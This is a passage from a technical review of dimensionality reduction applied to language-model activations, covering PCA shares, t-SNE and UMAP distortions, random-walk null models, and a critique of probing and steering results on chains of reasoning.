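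The first token's extreme activations explain this better. Delisle and Tan found that the first component's share in GPT-2 fell from 96.7 to 3.9 percent when they left out the first position. The leading axes in Salfati's experiment probably describe little besides that token. His paper is a single-author preprint from a company, and the perplexities come from only 16 held-out samples, so the exact values are less reliable than the pattern.

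### Shares measured in recent work

In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) studied written chains of reasoning from eight models, including Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B. They recorded the last layer's activation at the end of each sentence, which gave about 9,800 trajectories and 40,000 steps between sentences. About 40 principal components accounted for roughly 50 percent of the variance. Components are ordered by how much variance they account for, so the first three account for between about 3.75 percent (3/40 of that half) and 50 percent of the total.

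Carson and Reisizadeh chose 40 components as a practical compromise, because modeling the movement in thousands of dimensions would have taken too much computation. They first fitted one linear rule that predicts the next sentence's activation from the current one's. Its errors fell into clusters, so they fitted a second model that switches among four "regimes," each with its own linear rule. On held-out trajectories, this raised the share of variance predicted from about 51 to 68 percent. They interpret the regimes as phases of reasoning, such as breaking a problem down or putting together an answer, but the clusters could also come from pooling different tasks and models.

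The method assumes that moving the activation along a dropped direction barely changes where it goes next. A direction like the fourth axis in the example would violate this assumption. An appendix gives an upper bound on the effect that depends partly on the relative size of the movement outside the 40 axes. It lists this size as 0.50, but its own formula gives $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71. Both values are too large to justify the assumption. The appendix also applies the 50 percent figure to changes between sentences, while the main text applies it to the activations themselves.

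A second data set contained about 3,000 trajectories in which Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B-IT responded to prompts on twelve misinformation themes, some with misleading prompts inserted. Here, 40 components held about 87 percent of the variance. The narrower range of topics may explain the higher share. Using these 40 coordinates, a three-regime version of the method predicted whether the model would end up affirming the false claim, with accuracies of 88 and 85 percent. A projection can therefore keep enough information to answer one question while losing much of the rest. The size of the method's advantage over simpler ones is uncertain, because their accuracies are listed as 62 to 78 percent in the paper's text but 52 to 68 percent in a table.

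The share also varies between layers of the same model, as it did in Pythia-1.4B. In the smaller Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that the first two components together held 9 percent of the variance in the embeddings, 94 percent after layer 4, 53 percent after layer 10 and 8 percent after the final normalization. In three untrained copies of the model, the first component never held more than about 5 percent, so its dominance comes from training.

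Averaging and small samples can raise the share of variance that three axes capture. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) reports variance for condition averages, not single runs. The paper also plots other pairs of its first four components, because a three-dimensional view can distort the relationships between group centers. *PluriHarms* (2026) averages over all the tokens in each prompt. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) uses short prompts that follow a fixed template. Activations from a small set of prompts will look fairly low-dimensional for any model, because a few points cannot span many dimensions.

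| Source | Activations | Components | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delisle and Tan | Single layers of Pythia-160M | 2 | 8–94% |
| *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* | Averages at layer 1, low reasoning setting | 4 | About 64% |
| *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* | Averages at layer 1, high reasoning setting | 4 | About 61% |
| *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* | Six models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B | 30 | 40–90% |
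| Carson and Reisizadeh | Ends of sentences, eight models | 40 | About 50% |
| *PluriHarms* | Prompt averages from Qwen3-4B | 42 | 64% |
| *PluriHarms* | Prompt averages from Qwen3-4B | 119 | 95% |

The figures are not directly comparable because the layers, texts and scaling differ, but they do show that no fixed share is typical of language models. *PRISM* (2026) normalizes the activations of reasoning steps before applying PCA, and reports that the gains from adding components taper off only after about 128.

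Explained variance is also ambiguous when the axes are fitted to several layers together. Fernando and Guitchounts fitted theirs to all 64 recording points in Llama 3.1 8B, so their overall figure includes the large differences between layers. Their results for individual layers show that early layers need more components than later ones. They also trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to restore it, to reduce each activation to two numbers. It too restored early layers less accurately. They call the dynamics "remarkably low-dimensional" partly because of this result. But compressing any data to two numbers produces a two-dimensional path, so only the accuracy of the restored activations is evidence for the claim.

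Even random walks can concentrate most of their variance on a few components, so a high share of variance there is not evidence of an organized process.

### Random projection, t-SNE and UMAP

Random projection replaces the principal components with axes chosen at random, and it preserves distances well if there are enough axes. By a standard form of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, about 1,600 random axes are enough to keep every distance among 1,000 points within roughly 10 percent of its true value, however many dimensions the data have. Three axes are far too few. Even after rescaling to correct for the average shrinkage, a given projected distance has a 95 percent chance of falling between 0.27 and 1.77 times the true distance. One advantage of random axes is that nobody chose them to make a particular pattern visible.

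t-SNE and UMAP do not use fixed axes at all. They arrange the points on a plane so that neighbors in the full space stay neighbors on the map. t-SNE starts by giving each pair of points a weight. Seen from point $i$, the weight of point $j$ is proportional to

$$e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is their distance in the full space. The algorithm sets the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each point, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbors. It then moves the points around the plane until a similar calculation there gives similar weights.

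This is why a cluster's size on the map doesn't measure its spread in activation space. If an isolated cluster shrinks to a tenth of its size in that space, the widths of its points shrink by the same factor and the weights between those points stay the same, so the map hardly changes.

Gaps between clusters on the map are also unreliable. With a width of 1, a point 10 units away gets a relative weight of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, and a point 20 units away gets about $10^{-87}$. Both are practically zero, so doubling the gap in the full space has almost no effect on the map.

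UMAP connects each point to a set number of nearest neighbors, again adjusting the scale around each point. It then pulls connected points together on the map and pushes others apart. One setting controls how tightly the points can pack, so a cluster's size partly depends on the analyst's choice. The ICLR Blogposts article chose UMAP over t-SNE because UMAP better preserves relationships between distant groups, but it acknowledges the added dependence on settings.

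| Method | What it preserves | How to read distances |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | As much variance as possible on straight axes | A lower limit on the true distance |
| Random projection | All distances approximately, given many axes | Unreliable with two or three axes |
| t-SNE | Mainly which points are neighbors | Sizes and gaps are not distances |
| UMAP | Neighbors and some of the larger arrangement | Sizes and gaps are not distances |

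*Ptolemy* (2026), which uses UMAP to map data analyses, ranks the features of such a map by how much readers can trust them. Closeness between neighbors is the most reliable, followed by membership in a cluster. A large distance means only that two points are dissimilar, and twice the distance does not mean twice the dissimilarity. Empty regions may be artifacts, and absolute position has no meaning.

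Other researchers are more skeptical, even about neighbors. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) cites work by Chari and Pachter, who found that both methods often misrepresent neighborhoods and clusters in single-cell genomic data. It also cites evidence that t-SNE can fail to show real clusters. *DRtool* (2025) warns that both methods also often produce clusters from data that have none. Some distortion is unavoidable, because at most three points can be equally far apart on a plane, while 4,097 can be in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

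Methods that map points by their neighbors, such as t-SNE and UMAP, are still worth using to look for groups. Suppose activations form ten tight clusters whose centers are all equally far apart. The centers span nine dimensions with equal variance in each, so two principal components keep only 22 percent of the variance between them, and some clusters may overlap on the plot. A neighbor-based map can show all ten separately. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that t-SNE and UMAP are the most suitable methods for identifying clusters, and that analysts widely use PCA for this task although it is less suitable. It also reports that analysts commonly read distances between clusters from maps that do not preserve them.

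Neither method is likely to reveal the hidden direction in the earlier example. Both start from distances in the full space, where activations with different answers are only slightly farther apart than those with the same answer.

t-SNE is risky for plotting trajectories. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* cites earlier work which concluded that t-SNE is better suited to showing clusters and usually fails to show manifolds, the curves or curved surfaces on which data may lie. A break in a t-SNE path may therefore come from the method. The distance between successive activations in the full space shows whether the model's state really jumped there.

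## Curves and loops that appear in random data

PCA of a random walk, in which every step goes in a random direction, gives a smooth path on a few axes that capture most of the variance, even though such a path looks like the trace of an orderly process. An activation in the residual stream is the sum of all the updates up to that layer, so if the updates of different layers were unrelated, the activations would follow a random walk through the full space. Researchers can therefore use a random walk as a null model, which means they simulate data without the claimed structure and analyze it in the same way as the real data. Any feature of the plot that also appears in the null model is not evidence of structure.

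### Why a random walk looks like an arc

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a walk that follows the rule

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t,$$

where the steps $\xi_t$ are independent and average zero. Their result applies when the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps.

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically lie within about one degree of a right angle, so the steps of a random walk there are almost perpendicular to one another. If the steps have an average squared length of 1, then by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between the points at times $s$ and $t$ is very nearly $|s-t|$, the number of steps between them. The distances between points are therefore nearly the same in every such walk. Since a PCA plot depends only on these distances, apart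 from the arbitrary signs of the axes, the plots are nearly the same too.

A path of three perpendicular steps along the edges of a cube is enough to produce a U-shaped plot. The path runs through (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and never doubles back. Its first two principal components hold 88 percent of the variance. On these components, the four points lie at (0.85, 0.35), (0.35, −0.35), (−0.35, −0.35) and (−0.85, 0.35), so the path seems to descend, level off and climb again.

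For a longer walk, it is easier to use the $n \times n$ table of inner products between the centered points than the covariance matrix. Apart from a constant factor, the two have the same nonzero eigenvalues. For a random walk, the $k$th eigenvalue is

$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{2\left[1-\cos(\pi k/n)\right]} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2k^2},$$

where the approximation uses $1-\cos\theta \approx \theta^2/2$ for small angles. The sum of all the eigenvalues is $(n^2-1)/6$, as Moore and Ahmed (2017), in *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional*, had already calculated. Dividing one by the other gives the explained variance of component $k$ in a long walk:

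$$r_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

The first three components explain 60.8, 15.2 and 6.8 percent of the variance, or about 83 percent together, and the first twelve explain about 95 percent. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein give a different total variance, $n(n+1)/2$, which is correct only before centering and would make every share a third of its correct value. They then rescale the shares to add up to 1, which gives the correct formula.

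The eigenvectors are cosine waves, so the walk's coordinate on axis $k$ at time $t$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{k}\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right).$$

In units that put the start at 2 on the first axis, the path is as follows.

| Part of the walk completed | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| One quarter | 1.41 | 0 | −0.47 |
| Half | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Three quarters | −1.41 | 0 | 0.47 |
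| End | −2 | 1 | −0.67 |

On the first two axes, the curve is a parabola, $z_2 = z_1^2/2 - 1$. On the second and third axes, it crosses itself and encloses a loop. Such curves, in which each coordinate oscillates at its own steady frequency, are called Lissajous curves. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the projections closely matched the predicted curves.

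A reader could easily interpret the first axis of this plot as steady progress and the second as a process that builds up until halfway and then reverses. *The purposeful drunkard*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that people have interpreted plots of activations across layers this way, as showing one behavior that develops with depth and another that peaks and then returns to baseline.

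The turning point in a random walk falls in the middle because of where the recording starts and stops, not because anything happens there. If a researcher discards the second half of the walk and fits new axes, the turning point moves to the original one-quarter mark. The same check is easy to run on real data. If a turning point reflects an event at layer 16, it should stay near layer 16 when the researcher drops the last few layers and repeats the analysis.

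### Where the result holds and where it fails

The steps do not have to be equally likely in every direction. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein got the same curves from steps whose components were correlated and had unequal variances, and their argument only requires that the steps vary in many more dimensions than there are steps. A vertical trajectory through Llama 3.1 8B has at most 64 recording points in a 4,096-dimensional space, so it can easily meet this condition unless a few directions dominate the updates.

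Other changes to the walk change the plot without making it more meaningful. If all the steps share a constant drift, the first component of a long walk follows the drift and the remaining ones behave like those of an ordinary random walk. Momentum, where each step partly repeats the previous one, shifts more of the variance to the leading components of a short walk. Steps that shrink over time give the curve long tails. In a language model, the updates tend to grow with depth, so the curve may be lopsided, with its turning point away from the middle.

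The clean curve disappears when a random walk has few dimensions. In simulations for *the purposeful drunkard*, a walk in 5 dimensions looked erratic on its first two components, but walks in 100 and 500 dimensions seemed to move steadily from one side of the plot to the other. However, Moore and Ahmed found that the first component explained about 60 percent of the variance on average, whatever the number of dimensions or steps, although the share varied more from walk to walk when there were few dimensions.

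The formula also fails when the analyst pools many independent walks, because each walk moves in its own directions. When ten walks start from the same point in a space with far more dimensions than the total number of steps, the first three components hold about 26 percent of the variance instead of 83 percent. Each walk then appears as a straight ray from the starting point.

Pooling trajectories from many texts does not remove the arc if they share most of their steps. Suppose each layer adds nearly the same vector to the last token of every text, but the vectors for different layers are unrelated. A thousand texts will then follow nearly the same random walk, and their pooled plot will show a tight bundle bending around one arc. Although the tightness is a real property of the model, the bend is evidence only that unrelated updates accumulate. The curved average path that Fernando and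 Guitchounts found in Llama should also be compared with a random walk, as should the common path in GPT-2 that random tokens followed about as well as *Walden* did.

A random walk is a less suitable null model for a horizontal trajectory, because a token's activation is not the previous token's activation plus a step. A fairer comparison uses independent random points, or random points with the same correlation between neighboring tokens as the real data.

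A match with the null model does not show that a process is random. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also plotted the weights of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier, during training. In the middle of training, the paths strongly resembled those of a random walk, yet training produced a network that classified about 71 percent of the validation images correctly.

### A random walk with a pull toward a center

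Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied a walk in which each step first moves the state a fraction $a$ of the way toward a center and then adds a random step:

$$x_t = (1-a)\,x_{t-1} + \xi_t.$$

Without the random steps, the center would be an attractor. With them, the state keeps crossing the center in one dimension but almost never comes near it in thousands of dimensions.

The reason is that each random step is nearly perpendicular to the line back to the center, so it adds to the distance. Let $r$ be the distance at which the pull and the random steps balance, again with an average squared step length of 1. The pull reduces the squared distance to $(1-a)^2r^2$ and the random step adds 1, so

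$$r^2 = (1-a)^2r^2 + 1, \qquad r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{a(2-a)}}.$$

For $a = 0.1$, this distance is 2.29. It varies by only about 1 percent in 4,096 dimensions, so the state keeps wandering within a thin shell.

The plot looks very different if the researcher chooses the three axes before seeing this walk. Each axis captures on average only 1/4,096 of the squared distance between two points, so the plot multiplies a typical distance by $\sqrt{3/4096}$, or about 0.027.

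| For $a = 0.1$ | Full space | Three fixed axes |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the center | 2.29 | 0.06 |
| Movement in one step | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| Distance between two widely separated times | 3.24 | 0.09 |

Suppose the walk starts 10 units from the center along one of the plotted axes. After 50 steps, the pull has reduced that displacement to about 0.05 units. On a plot large enough to include the start, the path seems to reach the center and stop. In the full space, the walk is still 2.29 units from the center and still moves about 1 unit per step. The pull is real, but the apparent arrival is an effect of the projection. A researcher can detect the error by measuring the distance to the supposed endpoint and the distance between successive states in the full space. The same caution applies when a researcher displaces an activation, as Fernando and Guitchounts did, and sees it return to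 its old place on a plot.

One can also make the opposite mistake and miss a weak pull, because its effect takes many steps to show. With a pull of $a$ per step, a walk that starts at the center behaves like an ordinary random walk for roughly $1/[a(2-a)]$ steps. In simulations of 1,000 steps, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein could barely distinguish $a = 0.0001$ from no pull at all. Deviations became visible at $a = 0.001$, and at $a = 0.1$ the Lissajous curves were unrecognizable. By the same formula, a trajectory with 64 points is too short to reveal a pull much weaker than 0.8 percent per step.

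### Phantom oscillations and turning points

Random walks are one case of a more general effect. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, a 2023 paper by Shinn, identifies smoothness and shifts in time or space as two common properties of data that make PCA produce waves where the data contain none.

In smooth data, neighboring points are more similar than distant ones, so the covariance between two points depends mainly on how far apart they are in the sequence. Matrices with this pattern are called Toeplitz matrices. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped*, a short explanation with code for a walk of 200 steps in 1,024 dimensions, shows why their eigenvectors are approximately sine waves. The waves come from the similarity between neighbors, so they can appear even when the data do not repeat.

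To illustrate the effect of shifts, Konstantin (2012) starts with one list of 250 numbers, made by drawing 50 random values and repeating each five times in a row. He makes 1,000 copies, shifts each by a random amount and applies PCA. The components are sine and cosine waves, although the original list has no regular rhythm. Something similar could happen if a researcher measured a quantity along many texts and applied PCA to the resulting curves, and the quantity jumped at a different token in each text. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on Shinn's paper, makes the broader point that dimensionality reduction optimizes particular statistical features, which need not match the most intuitive explanation of the data.

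A turning point can still be meaningful, but showing this takes other evidence. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, 2025) trained 24 small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in their input. The number of distinct rules used in training varied between runs. A model can solve the task by memorizing those rules or by using ridge regression, a general method that also works for new rules. Carroll and colleagues recorded each model's predictions at 2,203 points in training and fitted one set of axes to all the runs together. Two axes accounted for 27.5 percent of the variance. For intermediate numbers of rules, the paths bent toward ridge regression before turning toward memorization.

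Carroll and colleagues warn that such turning points may not come from meaningful signals and should have independent support. They accepted their interpretation because a model's error on new rules fell as it approached ridge regression and rose again as it memorized, reaching its minimum at about the time the path turned on the plot. The design also supports this interpretation. They computed the predictions of both methods separately and projected them onto the plane without using them to fit the axes, so the paths bend toward a point that the PCA did not create. And because all the runs share the same axes and starting weights, a generic arc cannot easily explain why some paths turn and others do not.

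Evenly spaced recordings still gave noticeably different curves from recordings concentrated early in training. A comment under *the purposeful drunkard* suggests taking some turning points seriously, because if a process develops in stages, PCA may tend to align the first component with its progress and the turn with its midpoint. The commenter had only partly proved this and advised caution.

### Choosing a null model

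Shuffling the order of the activations is a weak control, though it is the most obvious one. PCA doesn't depend on order, so the points stay where they are and only the line connecting them changes, becoming tangled. Comparing the two lines shows that neighboring activations are similar, which is also true of a random walk.

Another comment under *the purposeful drunkard* suggests permuting the data to break their correlations and comparing the eigenvalues before and after. If each dimension is permuted separately, this test can reject the idea that the points are unrelated, but a pure random walk would pass it easily. With 64 points in 4,096 dimensions, the walk's first component holds about 61 percent of the variance before permutation and roughly 2 percent after. Permutation removes smoothness along with any other structure, so the test can't distinguish between the two.

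A better control keeps the smoothness and removes only the structure in question. For a path across layers, a researcher can measure the length of each step in the full space, give each step a random direction and add the steps up. The simulated path then goes through the same centering, scaling and PCA as the real one. Repeating this 1,000 times gives a range for any property of the plot, such as the explained variance or the position of the turning point. If three axes explain at least as much of the variance in 300 of the 1,000 simulated paths as in the real path, the real path's value is unremarkable.

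The simulation may need to match more than the lengths. If real updates vary mostly along a few directions, the simulated steps should too, and if successive updates tend to point the same way, so should successive simulated steps. When trajectories from several texts are pooled, the simulated trajectories should have as much of each step in common as the real ones do. Each addition makes the null model harder to reject and any remaining difference from the real data more informative.

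Distances in the full space give another test that does not depend on the axes. Moore and Ahmed averaged the squared distance over all pairs of points $s$ steps apart. Plotting this average against $s$ distinguishes several processes that can look alike on a few axes.

| Process | Average squared distance at separation $s$ |
|---|---|
| Random walk | Grows in proportion to $s$ |
| Steady movement in one direction | Grows in proportion to $s^2$ |
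| Random walk with a pull, once it is on the shell | Levels off at $2r^2$ |
| Repeating orbit | Returns to zero after each full period |
| Unrelated points | The same at every separation |

Moore and Ahmed developed the test to study the evolution of H3N2 influenza, which earlier work had mapped in five dimensions or fewer. The squared distance between the virus's average positions in different years grew linearly with the number of years between them, as in a random walk. They concluded that a random walk in fewer than ten dimensions was unlikely to have produced the data.

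They also proposed fitting the axes to one half of a walk and applying them to the other. In a random walk with many dimensions, later steps are nearly perpendicular to all earlier ones, so axes fitted to the first half capture little of the variance in the second. In 4,096 dimensions, three axes that captured 83 percent of the variance in the first half would capture, on average, 3/4,096 of it in the second, or about 0.07 percent.

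Moore and Ahmed simulated two random walks in 100 dimensions, one with equal movement in all directions and one in which 14 dimensions had 100 times the variance of the other 86. Ordinary PCA put most of the variance on the first component in both cases. They then took the PCA axes from the first half of each walk, projected 25-step stretches of the second half onto them, and averaged the results. For the first walk, the variance was about the same on every component, while the second walk's 14 larger dimensions stood out. This second method can therefore recover low-dimensional structure when it exists.

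A failure is harder to interpret for a path across layers, because the second half of the model has different weights and may make useful updates in new directions. Poor transfer shows that the axes describe only the early layers, but it doesn't show that the later updates are random.

Researchers also often fit the axes to some prompts and test them on others. This is a good way to check whether a shape depends on one particular set of texts. It cannot rule out an arc that comes from shared updates, because each layer adds much the same vector to the activations for new prompts as for the old ones. The arc will reappear even if the updates of different layers are unrelated.

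Moore and Ahmed also show that a held-out test can mislead. They simulated influenza data from a random walk in 100 dimensions, built maps from 90 percent of the distances and used them to predict the other 10 percent. Maps with more than two dimensions predicted no better than two-dimensional ones. The held-out distances came from the same walk as the rest, so the test could not show that the walk had many more than two dimensions.

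### Do single units rotate?

Fernando and Guitchounts reported loops in plots that do not use PCA. They plotted the value of each of the 4,096 coordinates ("units") of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream against its rate of change over the 64 recording points. They reported that the units made 10.74 rotations on average, compared with about zero after they shuffled the order of the layers 1,000 times for each unit. They described the paths as similar to unstable periodic orbits.

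Any smooth oscillation produces clockwise motion on a plot with its value on the horizontal axis and its rate of change on the vertical axis. The point moves right in the upper half of the plot, where the value is rising, and left in the lower half, where it is falling, so each rise and fall makes one turn. A sine wave traces an ellipse, and an irregular wave traces an irregular loop.

A random walk also rotates, and its expected number of turns is easy to calculate. Fernando and Guitchounts counted turns by adding up the changes of direction between successive segments of the path. With 64 points there are 63 segments and 62 changes of direction. Suppose a unit follows a random walk with steps drawn from a bell curve, and the rate of change at each point is half the difference between the next value and the previous one, the usual numerical method. Each change of direction is then clockwise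 with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.854,$$

and counterclockwise with probability 0.146. If the plot is scaled so that the segments have equal spread in both directions, the average change is a quarter of a turn either way. Changing the scale does not alter the expected total, so, apart from small effects at the two ends, the unit should make

$$62 \times \frac{0.854-0.146}{4} \approx 11$$

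clockwise turns. This is very close to the reported average of 10.74. Real updates vary in size and need not be independent, so the agreement does not show that the units follow random walks. But the number of turns gives no reason to think that they do anything more organized.

The shuffled control gives about zero because it breaks the link between the two axes, value and rate of change. Shuffling the finished points leaves each value with its old rate of change, which no longer matches the direction the value moves next. Recomputing the rates from the shuffled values would restore the link, and even unrelated values would then turn clockwise on average. The near-zero result therefore suggests that Fernando and Guitchounts shuffled the finished points. A stronger control would have used simulated walks with matched step sizes and computed their rates in the same way as for the real data.

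Other details also fit a random walk better than an orbit. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that most paths were "not particularly smooth" and changed direction abruptly from one recording point to the next. The loops often grew along the path and had several centers. A loop in one unit also doesn't show that the model's state follows a periodic orbit, because that unit can return to an earlier value and rate of change while the other 4,095 units have different values than before.

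## Plotting a chain of reasoning step by step

A natural way to plot a model's written reasoning is as a path with one point per step, all from the same layer. A random walk is a poor null model for such a path, so a researcher instead has to rule out simpler explanations for its shape, such as the wording of the steps, the amount of text written so far and the difficulty of the question.

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) plots such paths for three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Base has had only the initial training on text, Instruct was also trained to follow instructions, and R1-Distill was also trained on long chains of reasoning by a stronger model. The questions came mainly from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with 7,473 training and 1,319 test questions, and MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems. The prompt told the model to begin its steps with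 "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, and to put a special marker before the final answer. Sun and colleagues recorded the activation of the token just before each step label and just before the final-answer marker, so an answer with four steps gives five points per layer.

### A region for each step

The main plot is a t-SNE map of Instruct's activations, colored by step number. The colors mix in early layers and form separate regions in deeper ones. Because t-SNE can exaggerate clusters, linear probes on all 4,096 dimensions are better evidence. For each step number, Sun and colleagues trained a probe on 80 percent of the data to tell the activations before that step from all the others, then tested it on the remaining 20 percent.

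In all three models, the probe for Step 1 was more than 99% accurate at every layer, and the probe for Step 2 reached that level by layer 2. Later steps took more layers. For Step 5, accuracy was between 58% (Base) and 77% (R1-Distill) at layer 0 and passed 90% only after layer 6. Probes trained on one version of the model mostly scored above 90% on the others at their best layer. Probes trained on GSM8K also scored at least 85% on MATH-500 and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, when the answers used the same "Step" format.

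Sun and colleagues conclude that the model tracks its progress through the reasoning, but a simpler possibility is that it counts the steps. To write "Step 4:", the model has to produce the right number, which it can get by adding one to the number in "Step 3:" a few lines earlier. The activation before "Step 4:" could therefore differ from the one before "Step 3:" even if the steps contained no reasoning.

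Step 1 is easier still, because the text before it is the end of the prompt, which is the same for every question. The results at layer 0 support the same conclusion. Sun and colleagues recorded 33 activations per token, one for the embedding and one for each of the 32 layers. If layer 0 is the embedding, it contains only the token's identity, since Llama adds position and context later, through attention, so a probe that works there has learned which tokens tend to come before which markers. The probe for the answer marker scored above 0.99 at layer 0 in R1-Distill, but 0.93 in Base and 0.80 in Instruct, perhaps because R1-Distill is more consistent about the token it writes before the marker. Sun and colleagues instead attribute the difference to reasoning training, which they say speeds up convergence toward a region linked to finishing.

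To test whether the format explains the regions, Sun and colleagues asked Instruct to think step by step without prescribing a format. It still wrote "Step" markers in 64.5 percent of its answers. For the rest, they took activations at paragraph breaks, line breaks, list numbers or the ends of sentences. The original probes, without retraining, reached these accuracies at their best layers:

| Probe | Free-form answers |
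|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.93 |
| Step 2 | 0.84 |
| Step 3 | 0.83 |
| Step 4 | 0.84 |
| Step 5 | 0.88 |
| Final answer | 0.92 |

As a control, probes trained on randomly shuffled step labels averaged 0.59, but a constant answer would score higher. The free-form answers averaged about 5.3 segments, so each supplied roughly six activations, counting the one before the final answer. At most one of these came immediately before Step 3, so a probe that always output "not Step 3" would score about 0.84, or slightly less if the test left out steps after the fifth. The probes for Steps 2 to 4 did no better. The shuffled-label probes scored lower because their training gave both classes equal weight, which discourages a constant "no." The transfer to free-form answers is therefore weak evidence for the middle steps, unless the reported accuracies also weight the classes equally, which the paper does not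 specify. The accuracies on "Step"-format answers are mostly too high for this objection to apply.

### Right and wrong answers

Sun and colleagues also measured how far Instruct's activations move from one step to the next. They computed these distances in the full activation space at the last layer, so the results do not depend on a plot.

| Move | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 to Step 2 | 170.11 | 169.83 |
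| Second-last to last step | 79.91 | 75.65 |
| Last step to answer marker | 115.01 | 101.62 |

The first move is nearly the same length for right and wrong answers, while the last is about 12 percent shorter for wrong answers. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the two late moves do not overlap, but these intervals describe group averages, and individual answers may overlap heavily. The pattern also holds among answers with the same number of steps, so it does not come from mixing short answers with long ones. Sun and colleagues describe the paths as diverging, but distance measures only the length of a move, and two paths can head in the same direction and differ only in how far they go.

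To use the direction as well, they trained a linear classifier to predict whether the final answer would be right. They gave it the activation before the answer marker and the last move between steps, reduced to 128 principal components. They measured its success by AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC averaged 0.83 across layers and peaked at 0.87 at layer 29. When the classifier used only the move from Step 1 to Step 2, the average was 0.63.

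This result may not be visible in a low-dimensional plot, because a classifier can combine small differences along 128 axes, none of which need be visible on its own. The paper does not test how well a classifier would do with only three components, and it contains no figure in which right and wrong answers separate.

It is unclear whether the path helps predict correctness. Sun and colleagues argue that correctness depends on how the model reached its final state as well as on the state itself. But when they repeated the training with three random seeds, the last activation alone, reduced by PCA, had an AUC of 0.859 at its best layer, and the version with the last move had 0.853. This difference is far smaller than the variation between seeds.

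The paper's controls mainly address length and the model's own confidence:

| Input to the classifier | AUC at best setting |
|---|---|
| Number of steps only | 0.649 |
| Entropy and other features of the predicted next token | 0.765 |
| Late activations, with right and wrong answers balanced for length | 0.847 |
| Late activations, no balancing | 0.852 |

Length therefore explains little of the result, but difficulty is harder to rule out. The models always chose the most probable token, so each question had only one answer, and the right and wrong answers came from different questions. The classifier could be detecting hard questions. The weak result for early steps is some evidence against this, because the question is already in the context at Step 1, but the activations may not reflect a problem's difficulty until the model starts calculating. Sampling several answers to each question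 and comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would show whether difficulty explains the result.

The paper also doesn't test how well correctness can be predicted from the text alone. By the time the model reaches the answer marker, it has usually written out the calculation, and a second model might spot an arithmetic error by reading it. Without this baseline, readers can't tell whether the activations contain information about correctness that the written steps do not.

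The same classifier transferred poorly to other settings, which is a further reason for caution. Its AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on MATH-500 and 0.64 on MMLU. It fell to 0.60 on GSM8K answers in free format, even though the model and the type of question were the same. This suggests that much of what the classifier learned was specific to the required format. Sun and colleagues conclude that correctness predictors need recalibration for each setting.

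### The size of the steering gains

Sun and colleagues then used these results to change the model's answers. They averaged the activations of correct answers at each step to get an "ideal" trajectory in 128 components. When the activations for a new answer strayed too far from this trajectory, they pushed them back along the first 32 components. Accuracy rose from 75.44 to 83.04 percent on questions that took six steps and from 67.69 to 75.38 percent on those that took seven. It did not change on questions that took two, three or five steps, and it fell by 1.2 points for four steps and 3.23 points for eight.

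The groups differ greatly in size. The reported percentages imply that, among 1,245 questions, steering corrected 49 wrong answers and made 36 right answers wrong, a net gain of 13, or about 1 percentage point. If each changed answer were equally likely to be a correction or a new error, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in five. The six-step group looks more convincing, with 14 corrections and one new error, but it is the best of seven groups.

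In a second method, Sun and colleagues inserted a new "Step" marker in place of the final answer whenever the correctness classifier predicted an error, which made the model continue. This corrected 26 of the 90 wrong answers that the classifier had flagged but made 14 right answers wrong, a net gain of 12 among 1,319 questions, or 0.91 percentage points. Sun and colleagues also report gains of up to 35.4 points, but relative to inserting a phrase such as "Hmm, let me think about this more carefully" into every answer, which lowered accuracy by 36 points. Inserting the phrase only when the classifier predicted an error still left accuracy 0.61 points lower than with no intervention.

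Control over length was clearer. Adding or subtracting the average difference between the activations before the answer marker and those before the steps made answers shorter or longer. At low strengths, this changed accuracy by about 1 percent. At high strengths, the model repeated itself in loops, so the extra length no longer reflected extra work.

### Movement at every token

Sentence or step boundaries leave out most of what the model computes. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured two distances for every token $t$ and layer $\ell$:

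$$\Delta_{\text{time}} = \lVert h_{t,\ell}-h_{t-1,\ell}\rVert, \qquad \Delta_{\text{layer}} = \lVert h_{t,\ell}-h_{t,\ell-1}\rVert.$$

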